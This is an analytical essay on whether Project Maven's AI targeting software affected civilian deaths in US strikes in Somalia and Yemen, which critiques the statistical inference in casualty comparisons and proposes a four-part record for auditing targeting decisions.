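*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars with The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to use casualty records to judge a deployed targeting system. It examined civilian harm in Somalia before and after the arrival of Project Maven's software for analysing drone footage. Journalist Katrina Manson reported in her book *Project Maven* that the software reached the country's Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017.

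The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of this table follows from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
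| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled. Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits Maven's goals, which include finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. His main conclusion is that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

He also gives reasons not to blame the software for the whole increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant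 conclusions. The title of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but it could lead readers to infer a cause that the article doesn't establish.

Palantir, which joined the project after Google withdrew in 2018, replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contains no figures. Protecting civilians may not have been the aim of the people who built Maven. Inside Story's review of Manson's book concludes that they mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties.

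### Testing the inference

Most of the increase in deaths accompanied the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. This doesn't rule out a role for Maven, which may have made some of the extra strikes possible.

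The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The two shares, 1 in 7 of the earlier strikes and 1 in 5 of the later ones, represent only about 9 and 31 strikes. If the true share had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims could also explain the higher average.

The timing of the rule change matters more. The Intercept dated Trump's designation to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. If, hypothetically, 15 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in the 15 months before the designation and 49 in the nine months after it, strikes would have risen from 1 a month to 5.4 before Maven arrived, and only to 6.4 afterwards. A researcher could check the actual pattern using Airwars' dated entries, and splitting the "before" period at March 2017 would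 easily improve the study.

Later strike counts suggest that presidents' policies strongly affect the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and at least 190 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term. If the military kept using Maven there under Biden, the number of strikes varied widely while the software was in use.

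The records may also have changed, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019 and a different organisation collected it for part of the "after" period. The 153 alleged strikes can't all be declared air strikes, because Common Dreams gives 63 as the highest annual total before 2025, which allows only about 126 over two years. The rest may include undeclared strikes, ground operations or attacks by other forces.

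Target types and intelligence probably changed too. Under looser rules, commanders could attack people they would previously have left alone. A senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes. Software that correctly detects a car in a video cannot replace intelligence about who is inside it.

Evidence about the software's accuracy is also inconclusive. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. But developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so they may have been more accurate there.

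One case outside Somalia has a clearer connection to the software. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's detection was correct, but without it the men might have driven away. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026.

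### What a better comparison would need

A researcher could compare Somalia with a theatre of war that Maven didn't reach. The calculation would divide the change in Somalia by the change elsewhere:

(deaths after / deaths before in Somalia) ÷ (deaths after / deaths before elsewhere)

In Somalia, minimum deaths rose by a factor of 3.16. If deaths in the other theatre rose from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5, Somalia had about 26% more deaths than expected from the comparison. If they rose from 20 to 80, Somalia had about 21% fewer, and Maven would appear to have reduced deaths. The Somali figures are equally compatible with either result.

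The comparison would be fair only if the other theatre had a similar change in its rules at about the same time, similar targets and equally good records. Deaths in the two places should also have followed similar trends for several years beforehand, and commanders must not have moved many aircraft from one to the other. Iraq and Syria would not work, because Maven arrived there in the same month. Yemen might work, but researchers would first have to establish when staff there began using the system.

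Records of which strikes used AI would be better still. If Maven processed the footage for some strikes in Somalia and not for others in the same months, researchers could compare strikes on similar targets under the same rules. If the Pentagon has this information, it keeps it classified. In March 2026, Airwars reported that the US military had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in specific strikes, in which case there would be no records to declassify.

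### Yemen in 2024 and 2025

In Yemen, 339 US strikes reportedly killed 238 civilians in 2025, compared with 21 killed in 931 strikes in 2024. If these figures are accurate, civilian deaths per strike rose about 31-fold, from 0.023 to 0.70.

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) has different numbers for 2025. It reports at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. It cites an outside assessment that there were more than 1,000 strikes. It gives no separate total for 2024, so it supports neither half of the 31-fold comparison.

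The two totals for 2025 must use different definitions of a strike, because one campaign can't have had more strikes than the whole year. The 339 may count attacks, each with several bombs or targets, while the 1,000 may count each bomb or target separately. If the 931 strikes of 2024 also used the broader definition, the rate for 2025 should be at most 0.22, from 224 deaths in more than 1,000 strikes, and the rise would be about tenfold instead of 31-fold. Neither multiple is safe to quote until the source of the 931 explains what it counted.

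Two attacks account for most of the 2025 total. The Pentagon accepted that strikes on Ras Isa port killed 80 civilians and that a strike on a detention centre killed 68. Without those 148 deaths, Airwars' minimum would fall to 76, or about 0.08 per strike on the broader definition. Two decisions can therefore change a year's average even if staff generally choose targets the same way. An evaluator still can't discard the worst attacks, because preventing them is much of the purpose of a protective system.

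Several explanations for a real rise don't involve AI:

- Commanders may have chosen more dangerous targets. Most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff, and another strike hit the home of a sheikh and killed at least three of his children.
- The hour of attack may have changed. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 American operations, based on Airwars' data, which linked night and early-morning strikes to especially high civilian losses.
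- Commanders may have accepted more expected civilian deaths. The same investigation linked the toll to the rules for authorising strikes.
- The Pentagon had cut staff whose work was to protect civilians.
- Monitors may have documented the 2025 campaign more thoroughly.

The comparison also lacks a period without AI. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Central Command also runs American operations in Yemen, so unless its staff kept Maven out of the 2024 strikes there, the figures compare two years of AI-assisted targeting under different policies.

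### The people who keep the records

The United States still publishes more than most countries. Since 2018, Congress has required an annual Pentagon report on civilian casualties, which Airwars calls a positive example despite past delays and errors. In the report on 2025, the Pentagon accepts that 153 civilians died in three incidents in Yemen. For one of these, its toll of five is higher than Airwars' initial estimate of three or four, so the military doesn't always give the lower number.

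Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, which suggests how much the official count depends on outside reports and on having staff who can follow them up. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian harm mitigation teams matter because the expertise those teams used to plan less harmful attacks is also useful for investigating attacks afterwards. The annual report also omits any civilian harm from declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria, as well as the campaign against boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs.

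In Somalia, public reporting improved and then deteriorated. AFRICOM began quarterly reports on civilian casualties in 2020, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. In 2025 it stopped including casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in its strike announcements. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) notes that the announcement of a strike on 29 November gave little more than the date and a rough location. AFRICOM still investigates some allegations, as it did at Jamaame, but outsiders can no longer routinely compare its estimate for each strike with their own.

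Britain publishes no comparable report. Its government acknowledged only one civilian death in years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, from a drone strike in Syria in 2018. That total could mean that British crews were extraordinarily careful, or that nobody checked properly for civilian deaths. Only a record of what investigators did after each strike could show which explanation is right. If Britain introduced a targeting system and then reported no civilian deaths, the figure would not be evidence that the system was safe.

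### The minimum record for an audit

An armed force could make a later audit possible by keeping four linked entries for every target that it considers:

| Entry | What it should contain | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The output, the software version, the data behind it and the age of that data | Whether the system proposed the target, and why |
| Decision | Who approved or rejected the target, what they checked and how long they took | How often people caught mistakes |
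| Estimate | The civilian harm forecast for the chosen attack and for the alternatives | Whether forecasts were too low, and whether a less deadly option existed |
| Harm found afterwards | Deaths and injuries, the sources consulted and the remaining doubts | What the attack did, and how hard anyone looked |

The record has to include rejected targets. Without them, an auditor could count the mistakes reviewers missed but not the ones they caught. It also has to include targets that staff found without the software, as a baseline. Lawfare argues that the main fault in recent mistaken strikes is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI. Auditors could test that argument only if the record covered human decisions in as much detail as the software's output.

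An entry of "no harm found" can mean that investigators searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. Suppose a log contains 200 strikes with a combined forecast of 100 civilian deaths. Investigators examine 120 of the strikes, which had a combined forecast of 60 deaths, and find that 90 people died. If the auditor treats the other 80 strikes as harmless, the total is 90 and the forecasts appear slightly too high. If those strikes were also 1.5 times as deadly as forecast, they killed another 60 people and the true total is 150.

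Investigators should examine some strikes chosen at random instead of waiting for complaints, which are less likely to come from a remote village or a town under an armed group's control. They should also record a range for the number of deaths and a probability that their own force was responsible, so that an allegation just below the threshold of proof stays in the record.

Staff should write the first three entries before the attack, and the software should record any later changes. An inspector from outside the chain of command could read the classified parts, and the armed force could publish totals by month, type of target and whether staff had used the system. None of this would have required telling Shabibi which informant or satellite led to a strike in Somalia. Knowing whether staff had used Maven for each of the 153 strikes would have allowed a much better analysis.

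Police could keep a shorter version for dispatch software that records the score, the words officers heard, what they did, and any injury or death. The log would have to include calls that ended peacefully, because a department needs them to calculate what share of calls labeled "high risk" end in a shooting. With records of shootings alone, it could calculate only what share of shootings followed that label.
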